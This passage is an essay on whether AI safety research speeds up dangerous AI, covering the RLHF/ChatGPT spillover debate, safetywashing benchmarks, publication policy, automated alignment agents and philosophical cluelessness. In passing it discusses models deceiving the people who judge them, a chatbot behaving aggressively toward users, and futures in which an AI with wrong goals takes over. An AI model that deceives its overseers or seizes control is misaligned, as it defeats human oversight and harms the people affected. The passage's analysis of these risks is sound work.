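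A critic replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. The critic said ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. They estimated that these effects were equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

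Christiano thought people were excited about ChatGPT mainly because it was free, easy to use and built for conversation, and because they hadn't noticed how good language models had become. They would have noticed eventually, probably by the time GPT-4 came out. He believed a version trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

The available comparisons didn't settle this. Christiano had seen tests comparing two similar OpenAI models, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and the other with RLHF, and the difference was real but modest. Another commenter, who had tried the supervised model, found ChatGPT much better at dialogue. Microsoft then released a chatbot that behaved aggressively towards users. The critic, relying on someone's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, took this behaviour as evidence that companies needed the method to make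 a product they could sell. But someone else thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. The models in each comparison probably also differed in their training data, so none of the comparisons isolated the effect of RLHF.

#### From $10 billion to weeks

The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023, including spending inside companies like Google, would be $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano noted that $10 billion was 2–5% of this and said he was probably happy to agree with that figure. He guessed that a 2–5% rise in total investment would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) by one to two weeks. If the rise lasted only a year, he put the effect at less than a week.

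He didn't show the calculation, but a simple one gives a similar answer. If investment doubles every year, a lasting 2% rise puts it 10 days ahead of schedule, and a 5% rise puts it 26 days ahead. If investment drives half of AI progress, AGI arrives 5 to 13 days sooner.

The critic thought one to two weeks was too low because much of the extra money would go directly towards AGI. Most AI investment pays for applications, which he guessed did only a tenth as much per dollar to bring AGI closer. He therefore multiplied the harm by three to five, giving three to ten weeks. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies, which brought his estimate to 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano's estimate for the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT was one to four weeks. The dispute had begun with "a few days" against "$10 billion", but the two estimates now differed by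 a factor of roughly five.

### What decides the sign

The cost of the spillover is

T × f × v,

where T is the number of weeks by which dangerous AI comes sooner, f is the share of that acceleration owed to the safety work, and v is the value of a week. We can measure v in weeks of the whole safety field's ordinary work, so that v = 1 means that losing a week costs what the field normally achieves in one. The research is worth doing if the safety gained, in the same unit, is larger than this cost.

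The table uses the midpoint of each person's range for T. The critic gave a share of at least 50% for RLHF. Christiano gave no figure, so the 10% only illustrates his view that imitation would have worked nearly as well.

| Acceleration from ChatGPT | Share owed to RLHF | Safety gain needed if v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 weeks (Christiano) | 10% | 0.25 weeks |
| 2.5 weeks (Christiano) | 50% | 1.25 weeks |
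| 12 weeks (critic) | 10% | 1.2 weeks |
| 12 weeks (critic) | 50% | 6 weeks |

If RLHF gave the safety field the equivalent of three weeks of ordinary work, it did net harm only in the last row, so the critic needs to be right about both the acceleration and the share.

But the safety gain is much less certain than either of those. If RLHF was a necessary step towards methods that will control much stronger AI, it could be worth many months of the field's work, which is enough to make it good in every row. If the approach fails once models can deceive the people judging them, RLHF may have been worth almost nothing for safety, which would make it harmful on balance in every row. Christiano accepted that this second possibility would be a powerful argument against his work if true, because most of the benefits wouldn't be real. So the sign depends mainly on whether RLHF helps with dangerous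 systems, although the argument about the $10 billion was only about the harm.

#### What a week is worth

The value of a week also depends on when researchers lose it. Christiano thinks most of the safety community's work so far is less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, when the models are strong enough to show the dangerous behaviour. He also thinks faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. Suppose a product makes AI look a year more advanced. Dangerous AI may then come only six months sooner, because building chips and training people still take time. Researchers have lost a year with weak models and gained six months with stronger ones. If time with stronger models is worth twice as much, the gain cancels the loss and v is zero, and if it's worth more than that, the acceleration helped.

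This resembles the pause argument about w, the relative value of later work, and nobody has measured the quantity here either. Christiano himself thought that faster progress had probably changed from good to bad around the time of GPT-3. His reasoning is less reassuring for researchers today than it was for him, because if dangerous systems are close, the valuable period has already begun and little time remains to regain a lost week. An amount of spillover that might have been harmless in 2018 could therefore be harmful in 2026.

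### Whether others would have done the work anyway

If a company would have invented a method two years later, a safety researcher who publishes it now is responsible for only two years of its effects. This replaceability argument, which people often use to dismiss spillover, reduces the benefits as well as the harms. One commenter told Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work must have been roughly neutral.

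Christiano replied that doing it sooner matters. His team worked on RLHF before it had much commercial value, so alignment researchers could move on to the next problem early. Suppose a safety team publishes a method today, the method becomes profitable in three years, and a company would have invented it by then anyway. Researchers get three extra years with the method, and no company earns more in the meantime. If the company would have needed five years, the safety team's work gives companies two years of profitable use they would not otherwise have had. Replaceability therefore favours safety research done well before anyone can sell the result.

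A researcher who uses this argument should be able to say who else would have done the work. Christiano pointed to John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, and thought Schulman would have done something equally good without him. The critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if somebody had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. The critic knew of only one other company with its own RLHF team, Anthropic, which drew much of its staff from the same group of people. A company with no ties to AI safety that was already working on RLHF would have been better evidence.

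In a longer reply titled "Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve", the AI safety company Conjecture argued that few researchers work at the frontier of AI, so even simple ideas can go unnoticed for years. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique a few years before it spread. Christiano doubted that the delay mattered. He thought people at AI companies had discussed the idea many times, and that it became popular when models were good enough to use it.

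Conjecture also argued that progress is roughly exponential, so a small push early on has large consequences later. But in a purely exponential process, a push that doubles capability brings every later milestone forward by only one doubling time. Advancing the field by a week makes dangerous AI arrive a week sooner. Conjecture's graph looked alarming because the "small" push it showed was about a third to a half of all the remaining progress. The effect of a push could grow over time in a different model, for instance if AI speeds up AI research, but that would need a separate argument.

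Conjecture's better point was that many small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher ignores their own, which is a good reason not to treat a few days' acceleration as zero. But the safety gains add up too, so a hundred projects that each do more good than harm are still good together. Conjecture also wanted extra scrutiny of arguments for advancing capabilities, because people can gain money and prestige by believing them. That is reasonable when a company makes the argument about its own product. One researcher replied that alignment researchers where he had worked didn't feel those incentives much.

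### Measuring the balance between safety and capabilities

Researchers can avoid much of this speculation by measuring the direct gain. Hendrycks and Mazeika want them to report how much each new method improves a safety measure and how much it improves measures that correlate with general capability, such as accuracy in recognising images or scores in video games. A method that raises only the safety measure makes models safer than they would have become by default. If a method raises both, its effect on total risk is unclear, because a more capable model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage.

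They suggest that safety researchers should improve the ratio of safety to capabilities, and that more cautious researchers should avoid capability gains altogether. The cautious standard is easier to defend, because the ratio can improve while the danger grows. A method that makes models 10% safer by some measure and 5% more capable improves the ratio, but the harm from bringing dangerous AI closer may outweigh the safety benefit.

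Some researchers say they must advance capabilities to study the problems of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected safety problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build better models. This is a strong answer when thousands of other people are working on capabilities.

The two measurements don't account for investment. A method that made a chatbot more polite but no smarter would pass both, even if it brought in billions of dollars. The measurements would still help a regulator enforcing a compute cap decide which research counts as capability work.

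#### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A safety benchmark may itself measure capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this happens. They scored chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. A single factor accounted for about 71% of the variation in these scores, so they used it as a general capability score. They calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

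| Benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | answers hard science questions | 77.7% |
| GCG | resists computer-generated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% |
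| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely reflected general capability and training compute. They call it safetywashing when someone presents a capability gain as a safety gain, for instance when a company trains a larger model and advertises its better TruthfulQA score.

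How closely a safety measure tracks capabilities can depend as much on its formula as on its subject. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with models' accuracy on a test of general knowledge, because it also depends on accuracy. Root mean square calibration error removes that component, and its correlation with accuracy was only 20.1%.

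These correlations do not measure spillover, because they compare different models and a funder wants to know what a particular method does to one model. A method could raise a model's TruthfulQA score without making it more capable at anything else, and a defence against attacks, an area with a low correlation, could unexpectedly make training cheaper. The study is a better guide to which problems need work. Safety properties that improve as models become more capable will probably improve without dedicated work, but sycophancy and knowledge of weapons increase, so they need separate effort.

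Later studies give reasons for caution about the numbers. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether an AI agent's behaviour is risky. The correlation between models' scores and their general knowledge, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.71 under one scoring method. It was only 0.16 for specificity, which measures how often a model correctly recognises harmless behaviour. The specificity correlation had been 0.85 with the first nine models, but fell when the sample grew to 20. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so some of their correlations might also change with a different sample.

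A low correlation is also hard to interpret. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability usually rank models in a similar order, while tests of the same safety concept do not. The safety tests may still be sound, because a concept like fairness may have several unrelated parts. But a safety benchmark that correlates weakly with capability may also correlate weakly with other tests of the same property, so a funder should ask for results on more than one.

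Safety can still improve separately from capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, concludes that the two are only partly correlated. Training aimed specifically at safety made agents much less vulnerable than would be expected from greater capability alone.

### What to publish, and the cost of too much caution

A researcher who finds that a result would advance both safety and capabilities still has to decide whom to tell. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a particular safety benefit. Someone who had worked under the policy later said that he and his colleagues had been too cautious. They had feared that their way of thinking would spread through other alignment researchers to OpenAI and speed up its work, but he thought they hadn't had enough evidence for this.

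Soares favours a narrower rule. He supports interpretability research but encourages researchers to keep private any findings that could significantly advance the most capable models.

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that such caution has gone too far. Researchers who don't talk to each other make slower progress, and the people who build frontier models can't use safety methods they have never seen. If everyone who worries about AI risk leaves the field, fewer respected AI researchers will be left to tell governments that the risk is real. The essay adds that promising alignment work will often have implications for capabilities, because learning to build a safe general intelligence involves learning to build one at all. It doesn't assess how much delay this caution achieves, so it shows that caution has drawbacks but not that they outweigh the benefits.

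A commenter on Conjecture's reply estimated the harm from spillover at 1–10% of the value of safety work, and thought the true figure was nearer 1%. If he is right, a field that avoided the riskiest 30% of its topics would give up a large part of its output to prevent a very small harm. But his estimate is an average, and spillover is probably very uneven. A few results may cause most of it, and those are the ones to withhold.

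A researcher can also share a result only with selected people. Suppose publishing would be worth three weeks of the field's safety work and would bring dangerous AI one week closer. Sharing the result privately with a few safety teams would be worth two weeks and, allowing for leaks, would bring dangerous AI 0.2 weeks closer. If each week lost is as bad as losing v weeks of safety work, the net value is 3 − v weeks for publishing and 2 − 0.2v weeks for private sharing. Publishing is better only if v is below 1.25.

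A researcher who replied to the essay prefers such case-by-case decisions. He described an idea that would be important for AGI and that others are bound to discover on the way there. He would keep it to himself and return to it once somebody else had published it. Christiano made the usual replaceability argument that early publication did little harm because others would get there anyway. This researcher thinks that waiting does little harm for the same reason. Which of them is right depends on whether safety researchers can use the idea in the meantime. They could with RLHF, if Christiano is right that harder problems had to wait for a working basic version. If nobody can use the idea for safety until models are much stronger, publishing it early only helps capabilities.

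### When AI systems do the research

AI agents can now do some alignment research themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* asked whether models could speed up alignment research as they were speeding up AI development. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They built agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and resistance to attacks, with five agents working on each problem in parallel. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small open models for about 30 minutes at a time, and shared the results.

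The best methods improved all ten behaviours and also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

The comparison makes the agents look better than they are, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

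The study doesn't show how much the methods advanced capabilities. The agents' methods had to pass tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, but they failed only if they made a model significantly worse, so a method that made it more capable would have passed. The best methods left general knowledge unchanged or better on eight of the ten problems and mathematics on seven, while instruction-following fell on all ten. The tests were too small to reliably detect changes of less than about 11 points. There is therefore no sign of a large direct gain, but nobody tested skills such as programming or long-term planning. Researchers could measure any gains with little extra work by recording improvements as well as losses on a wider set of tests.

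The software that runs the agents may matter more than the methods they found. Anthropic released it for anyone to use. The agents propose a method, train a model, look at the score and try again, and they could do the same with a mathematics benchmark instead of a deception benchmark. Replaceability is a good defence, at least for the leading companies, because they already use agents for capability research. It is weaker for smaller developers that have no such system.

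In a simple model where automation speeds up both alignment and capabilities research, it helps only if it speeds up alignment more. Suppose dangerous AI is 24 months away. If automation makes capabilities research three times as fast, dangerous AI arrives in eight months. If alignment research becomes twice as fast, those eight months produce 16 months' worth of work at the old speed, compared with 24 months' worth without automation.

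Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour and a benchmark gave a quick score. Some serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, so each attempt to prevent them takes much longer to judge.

Cheap automated research also makes it less useful to keep simple ideas secret. If agents can find a training method in an afternoon, a rival's agents can probably find it too, so withholding it delays the rival little and publishing it adds little. Good tests become scarcer than ideas, because improvements on one test may not carry over to others. That happened when Chen and colleagues' agents trained against a single benchmark, and the team needed several benchmarks plus a hidden one to get a result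 they could trust. A safety group might therefore publish its methods freely but keep some of its tests private, because a developer's agents can train a model to pass any test they can use. A funder who wants automation to favour safety could pay for tests of failures that emerge only over days of work, where slow feedback holds alignment research back most.

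## When no estimate of the sign can be trusted

The break-even test needs a probability, and in the cases so far someone has supplied one, if only as a guess. Some philosophers argue that nobody can justify such a number for an action's total consequences. If they are right, a person who gives a pause a 25% chance of doing net harm has no better grounds for that figure than for 45%. With a benefit of 3 and a harm of 6, the pause's expected value is positive at 25% and negative at 45%.

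### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. Stopping delays them both, and they in turn delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child it is. Everything that child does is then partly a result of Greaves's stopping, and probably matters much more than one safe crossing.

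The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that remote effects die away like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of changed lives grows with each generation. The actual good and bad effects don't cancel out either. If an action has many independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number, so a hundred times as many effects make it ten times as large.

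But these effects cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. Greaves thinks we should give both stories equal probability, so they add nothing to the difference in expected value. She calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

Her answer relies on a principle of indifference, by which we give possibilities equal probability when we have no evidence favouring one over another. The principle is controversial because its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the chance that it is red could be one half (red or not red) or one in however many colours you list. Greaves concludes that the principle needs limits, but that the matching stories about the old lady fall well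 within them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes her distinction and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

Complex cluelessness, by contrast, arises when we have some reasons to expect one action's remote effects to be systematically better than another's, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Saving children changes the size of the population, and people disagree about whether the world has too many people. Outside funding might also make governments less inclined to provide health care. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out. Nor is there a plausible principle for assigning a claim a probability of 50% whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

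All three AI cases contain both kinds. A pause would change which engineers meet and have children, but so would carrying on, so we can ignore that effect. The effects people argue about are complex. A pause gives researchers time but may lead to faster progress once it ends. Safety staff can stop a release or help their employer race. A safety method can make a model both safer and more capable.

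How well we can weigh these reasons depends on the kind of work. Technical research is the easiest case, because researchers can measure a method's direct effect on capabilities before they publish it. Safety work inside companies is harder, because nobody can observe the same company without its safety team. A pause is probably the hardest. Its designers can reduce the overhang by ending it gradually, but no one has a useful estimate of the chance that whoever enforces it will abuse that power. For someone who counts every consequence until the end of time, all three are cases of complex cluelessness, because even when we can measure a gain in safety well, we don't know what sort of future people will use it to build.

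### A range instead of a number

Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in this position has a set of probabilities for each claim instead of a single one. The set contains every value the evidence doesn't rule out. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability.

In the example with B = 3 and H = 6, the expected value is 3 − 9p. If the person's belief about the harmful case spans every probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the expected value ranges from 1.2 to −1.5, and the action has no single sign. The range means that her evidence doesn't determine a single probability, which is a stronger claim than that she is unsure which one is correct.

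Averaging the range does not settle the sign, because three reasonable ways of averaging give three different results. The ordinary mean of 0.2 and 0.5 is 0.35, which gives an expected value of −0.15. The geometric mean, which forecasters sometimes use, is about 0.316 and gives about +0.15. If she takes the geometric mean of the odds instead, she gets a probability of exactly one third and an expected value of zero.

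An indeterminate sign also differs from an expected value of zero. If the action's value were exactly zero, any bonus, however small, would make it worth doing. Here a bonus of 0.5 moves the range to between −1 and 1.7, so the sign is still indeterminate.

Even so, an imprecise belief can support some comparisons. Suppose a gentler version of the action has the same benefit and the same unknown p, but a harm of 5. Its expected value is 3 − 8p, which is higher than 3 − 9p for every value of p in the range, so the person can prefer the gentler version without knowing whether either version is better than doing nothing.

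### Mogensen's argument

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) applies this to the seemingly easy choice between donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation and donating to the Against Malaria Foundation. Make-A-Wish grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation saves a young child's life for about $4,500. But saving a life is better than granting a wish only if the other effects are equal, and Mogensen thinks we have very little idea whether they are.

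Studies disagree about whether preventing child deaths makes a population grow or shrink in the long run. Either outcome could have bad effects, and either might slightly change the risk of human extinction. Bostrom calculated that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, a change a hundred million times smaller would matter as much as the life of one child saved by bednets.

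Mogensen then adds maximality, a rule for choosing with imprecise probabilities. Under this rule, we should prefer one option to another only if it has a higher expected value under every probability in our set. If Make-A-Wish comes out ahead on even one reasonable set of estimates, someone who cares only about the total good has no reason to prefer the malaria charity. She has no preference between the two, though she doesn't have to think they are equally good. The same would hold for a pause when p runs from 0.2 to 0.5, because pausing has the higher expected value at the low end of that range but not at the high end.

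The argument depends on how wide the range is. Mogensen acknowledges that he can't prove a rational person's beliefs must be so spread out, and appeals to an intuition he thinks is widely shared. If the evidence justified only a range from 0.2 to 0.3, the pause would have a positive expected value across the whole range.

Maximality is also open to dispute. Mogensen discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which someone offers you two bets in quick succession on the same claim. The first pays $15 if the claim is false and costs you $10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees you $5. But if you can't narrow the claim's probability beyond a range of 0.2 to 0.8, the expected value of each bet alone ranges from −$5 to $10, so maximality lets you refuse both. A funder could make a similar mistake by judging two grants separately when each would do well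 exactly when the other does badly.

The alternatives to maximality also have problems. One rule that Greaves considers permits an action only if no probability in the set favours an alternative. When the estimates disagree, it forbids both pausing and not pausing, so nobody can obey it. Another rule compares only each option's worst expected value. It would reject the pause, since −1.5 is below zero. Mogensen objects that rationality can't require such pessimism. This rule also seems to favour caution only because the example gives inaction a value of exactly zero.

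*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* also objects that, under maximality, the most extreme estimates in the set determine the verdict, even though the edge of the set is vague. With these stakes, the action is good throughout a range that ends at 0.32, but its sign is indeterminate if the range ends at 0.34. Nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish the two. The objection is strong when a range barely crosses the break-even probability, but much weaker when the range runs from 0.2 to 0.5, because more than half of that range lies on the harmful side.

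### The argument from unawareness

Mogensen's doubts concern effects that people have described. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues more generally that we should sometimes decline to call one outcome more likely than, less likely than or as likely as another. Later that year, DiGiovanni argued that this applies to nearly everything an altruist might try, because of what he calls unawareness. We haven't thought of some possible outcomes at all, and we describe the rest too coarsely to evaluate them. For example, "An AI with the wrong goals takes over" covers both a future in which the AI treats other minds well and one in which it creates suffering on a huge scale.

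*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) restates the argument in three premises. The argument concerns impartial altruists, who give equal weight to everyone's welfare, wherever and whenever they live.

1. To prefer an action on impartial grounds, you need some reason to think that an idealised version of yourself, who could add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no such reason in either direction, and any number you pick is arbitrary.
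3. Your understanding is in fact that coarse, for every pair of actions open to you.

An impartial altruist should therefore suspend judgement about which action is better.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which DiGiovanni supports partly by looking at how people come across new considerations. Someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds might learn that her campaign could help a hostile AI win public sympathy. She should probably become more pessimistic about what else she has missed, but how much more depends on how ideas reach her. People notice the considerations that interest them and read what their friends read, so the ones she knows about may be a biased sample, and she can't tell in which direction.

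He also points to past reversals. Early warnings about AI risk looked clearly good, but they may have encouraged people to found the companies now racing to build AI. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people remember the arguments that overturned a plan better than the many that changed nothing. Some of the reversals also involve risks that people knew about but underestimated, which is a reason to estimate more carefully rather than to stop estimating.

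#### A worked example

DiGiovanni tests his argument on AI control, research on keeping AI systems in check even if they have bad goals. He considers four kinds of long-term future and makes what he calls wild guesses about how good each would be and how control research changes its chance of happening. The table gives two sets of these guesses, which differ in one number.

| Who shapes the long-term future | Change in probability | Value, first guess | Value, second guess |
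|---|---|---|---|
| AI with the wrong goals | −2.0 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans | +1.0 points | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anyone else, or nobody | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| **Net effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

The sign changes when the value of a benevolent human future falls to about 1.4, or twice the value of the AI's future. The threshold is this high because nearly half of the probability taken from the AI goes to futures with no value. Most people would say that a future run by benevolent humans is far more than twice as good as one run by an AI with the wrong goals, so by their values the research is good in this scenario.

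In a second pair of estimates, DiGiovanni keeps all the values fixed but assumes that the research raises the chance of an AI takeover by half a percentage point, perhaps because companies become complacent, instead of lowering it by the same amount. The net effect falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045. The first pair illustrates a failure of outcome robustness, and the second a failure of implementation robustness.

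Greaves and her fellow philosopher William MacAskill doubt that imprecision goes nearly this far. In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, they deny that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce AI risk would "save only 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation". DiGiovanni replies that they greatly understate how easily such work could backfire.

Greaves and MacAskill report the range they find reasonable, and DiGiovanni picks the guesses that go into his table, so neither side derives its range from evidence. The AI cases give DiGiovanni some support, since a pause that ends in a sudden jump and a safety method that starts a commercial race are both plausible ways for good work to do harm. But they also count against the claim that we can say nothing, because the harm in each case depends on particular conditions, such as an abrupt end to the pause, and people can find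 out whether some of those conditions hold.

### Replies to the argument

#### Planning beats not planning

One reply, from an online discussion of AI safety research, compares the research to preparing for a board game. Two equally skilled teams receive the rulebook an hour before play. One team studies it, and the other throws it away and watches television. The first team has no feedback yet, and some of its ideas will turn out to be bad, but most of us would still bet on it.

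This is persuasive for any goal that people can recognise when they reach it. If the aim is to prevent an AI system from killing large numbers of people in the next twenty years, people who have thought about how that might happen should do better than those who haven't. But when the aim is the best total consequences, the comparison assumes the point in dispute, because the players have a rulebook that defines winning and impartial altruists have nothing like it. Published safety research can also sometimes help people build a better opponent, which the team's notes can't do.

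Still, the reply makes a good point about particular projects. Suppose someone studies what happens if a programmer accidentally reverses a plus or minus sign in an AI's goal. The benefit is easy to describe, and it is hard to think of a harm of similar size. DiGiovanni would say that not thinking of one proves little. But if several people have looked hard for a serious harm and found none, that is some evidence that none exists.

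#### Intuitions are better than chance

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats the problem as one of fragile beliefs. On his view, we can use our best guess for now even if new information would easily change it. DiGiovanni quotes him as saying that forecasters beat chance on hard geopolitical questions without modelling every cause, so similar thinking should give better-than-random guesses about which actions are good.

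If the stakes of two options are equal, a guess that is right 51% of the time is enough to decide between them. DiGiovanni disputes that anything justifies the 51%. People who forecast wars are predicting familiar human behaviour, and they find out whether they were right. Nobody has ever found out whether they correctly predicted which of two actions was better for the whole future, so our intuitions about this might track something other than the truth, such as which arguments our colleagues like.

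Lewis's case is strong for the individual steps of an argument. Forecasters can say something useful about whether investors will keep spending during a pause, or whether a rival will bring forward a release, and they will see the result within a few years. The case doesn't apply to estimates of how much better a human future would be than an AI's.

#### Unknown effects fade or cancel

MacAskill replies that effects such as changing who gets born over thousands of years cancel out. That reply works for these effects because they are cases of simple cluelessness. Some people extend it to all the considerations nobody has found yet, but DiGiovanni answers that these no longer balance once someone finds one. The campaigner for digital minds has just learned something about the kind of consideration she tends to miss. It would be a remarkable coincidence if her reasons to be more optimistic about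 the rest exactly balanced her reasons to be more pessimistic.

Robi Rahman, a commenter, thought this was good news, because if a discovery shows which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions at once, and that it is unclear what the total correction should be.

The idea that effects fade is more plausible than Greaves's example of the old lady suggests. If one company's decision only brings forward something that another would have done a year later, the world may look much the same after a century either way, apart from who is alive. This reply is harder to defend for AI, because whoever controls the most capable systems might be able to make their power permanent, in which case a small difference at that moment would last.

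*A case for ignoring unawareness* defends a practical version of the reply: give more weight to simple and robust arguments, and leave unawareness aside. This is sensible when someone tries to overturn a plan with one long chain of reasoning. It is less convincing as a way to estimate a plan's total effect. Complicated effects far outnumber simple ones, and DiGiovanni thinks they could matter a great deal together even if each is improbable.

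#### We have to choose anyway

Soares points out that people must act, and so must turn their uncertainty into a decision. He imagines having to name an exact minute with a gun at your head, and says you should name the best minute you can, even though it feels absurd. DiGiovanni accepts that we have to choose, but denies that this gives us an impartial reason for what we choose, just as we learn nothing about what is in two sealed boxes from having to pick one.

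Lewis and Carl Shulman make a stronger claim, that people who use precise probabilities make better decisions in practice. DiGiovanni objects that this is circular, because saying that a method gives better decisions on average requires averaging over some set of decision problems, and choosing the weights already assumes precise probabilities. His objection seems right for the far future, where nobody can score the results, but much less convincing for ordinary forecasting, where we can count how often each method was right.

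The related idea of betting that cluelessness is false rests on confusing having no determinate sign with having a value of zero. The argument is that if we are clueless, we lose nothing by acting on our best guess, so we may as well do it in case we aren't. But suppose there is a 10% chance that a best guess of +0.5 is justified, and otherwise the range from −1.5 to 1.2 applies. The combined range is −1.3 to about 1.1, so the sign is still indeterminate.

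*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* accepts that a better-informed evaluator's verdict is what counts, but argues that we can reach this verdict indirectly, as people do when they follow a doctor's advice without understanding it. The idea is promising where somebody does know more, but nobody has yet identified such a person for the total consequences of an AI pause.

#### The conclusion is absurd

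Some critics, including Mogensen himself, think certain actions are so obviously better than others that any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni largely disagrees. When a critic asked about torturing one's family and friends, he agreed that impartial concern for total consequences doesn't determine whether that is worse than giving $100 to an animal charity. He added that other moral norms forbid the torture, so we don't need impartial altruism to rule it out.

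Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a good reason to reject the argument, even without knowing which premise is false. DiGiovanni replies that we can't just see which action has the better total consequences, the way we might see that torture is cruel. We would have to weigh those consequences, and he thinks intuition can't do that. He may be right that our confidence in the torture case comes from the cruelty. If so, we can learn little from it about choices like a pause, where no option is cruel in itself.

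### Why it can't favour waiting

If nobody can say whether a grant does good, it doesn't follow that a funder should keep the money. Refusing the grant also has consequences that continue indefinitely into the future. The applicants will do something else, the money will go somewhere else, and a dangerous model may go unnoticed. The sign of the grant depends on how it compares with refusal, so if unawareness makes that sign indeterminate, it makes the sign of refusal indeterminate too. In the worked examples, inaction has a value of zero only because every other option is measured against it.

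Strategy research has the same problem. Someone who saves her money until she understands more may inspire others to do the same and miss an opportunity that won't come again. Someone who studies an intervention may grow attached to it and try something worse than she would have done otherwise. DiGiovanni raises both possibilities and concludes that even quiet research and saving have an indeterminate sign for an impartial altruist. The case for research must therefore rest on probabilities that people are prepared to defend, which they can then use to calculate the value of an answer.

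So the argument counts equally against pausing and not pausing. A critic who opposes a pause because "we have no idea what a pause would do in the long run" overlooks that we don't know the long-run effects of not pausing either. A company makes the same mistake when it objects to regulation because the effects are unknown, while training a new model whose effects are also unknown.

Finding an action that is better than doing nothing doesn't settle the choice either. Suppose that a small grant has an expected value between 0.1 and 0.2 and a pause has one between −1.5 and 1.2. Only the grant is better than doing nothing under every estimate. But the pause is much better than the grant under some estimates, so maximality gives no reason to prefer the grant.

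### The reasons that remain

DiGiovanni's argument applies to impartial altruism and other values that reach very far. Most people also have nearer concerns, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

The most obvious are effects on people alive today. A parent who wants her children to survive the next twenty years doesn't need to know whether humans or aliens would make better use of distant galaxies. If she leaves such questions out, her range for the harmful case might shrink from 0.2–0.5 to 0.2–0.3, which would put the expected value between 0.3 and 1.2. Because that range is entirely positive, she would have a reason to support the action and could go back to the break-even test.

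How far the range shrinks depends on the case. DiGiovanni warns that if AI speeds up technology enough, the next five or ten years could be as hard for us to foresee as a century was for someone in 1900. Living people also have conflicting interests, since a delay that prevents a catastrophe may also postpone a cure.

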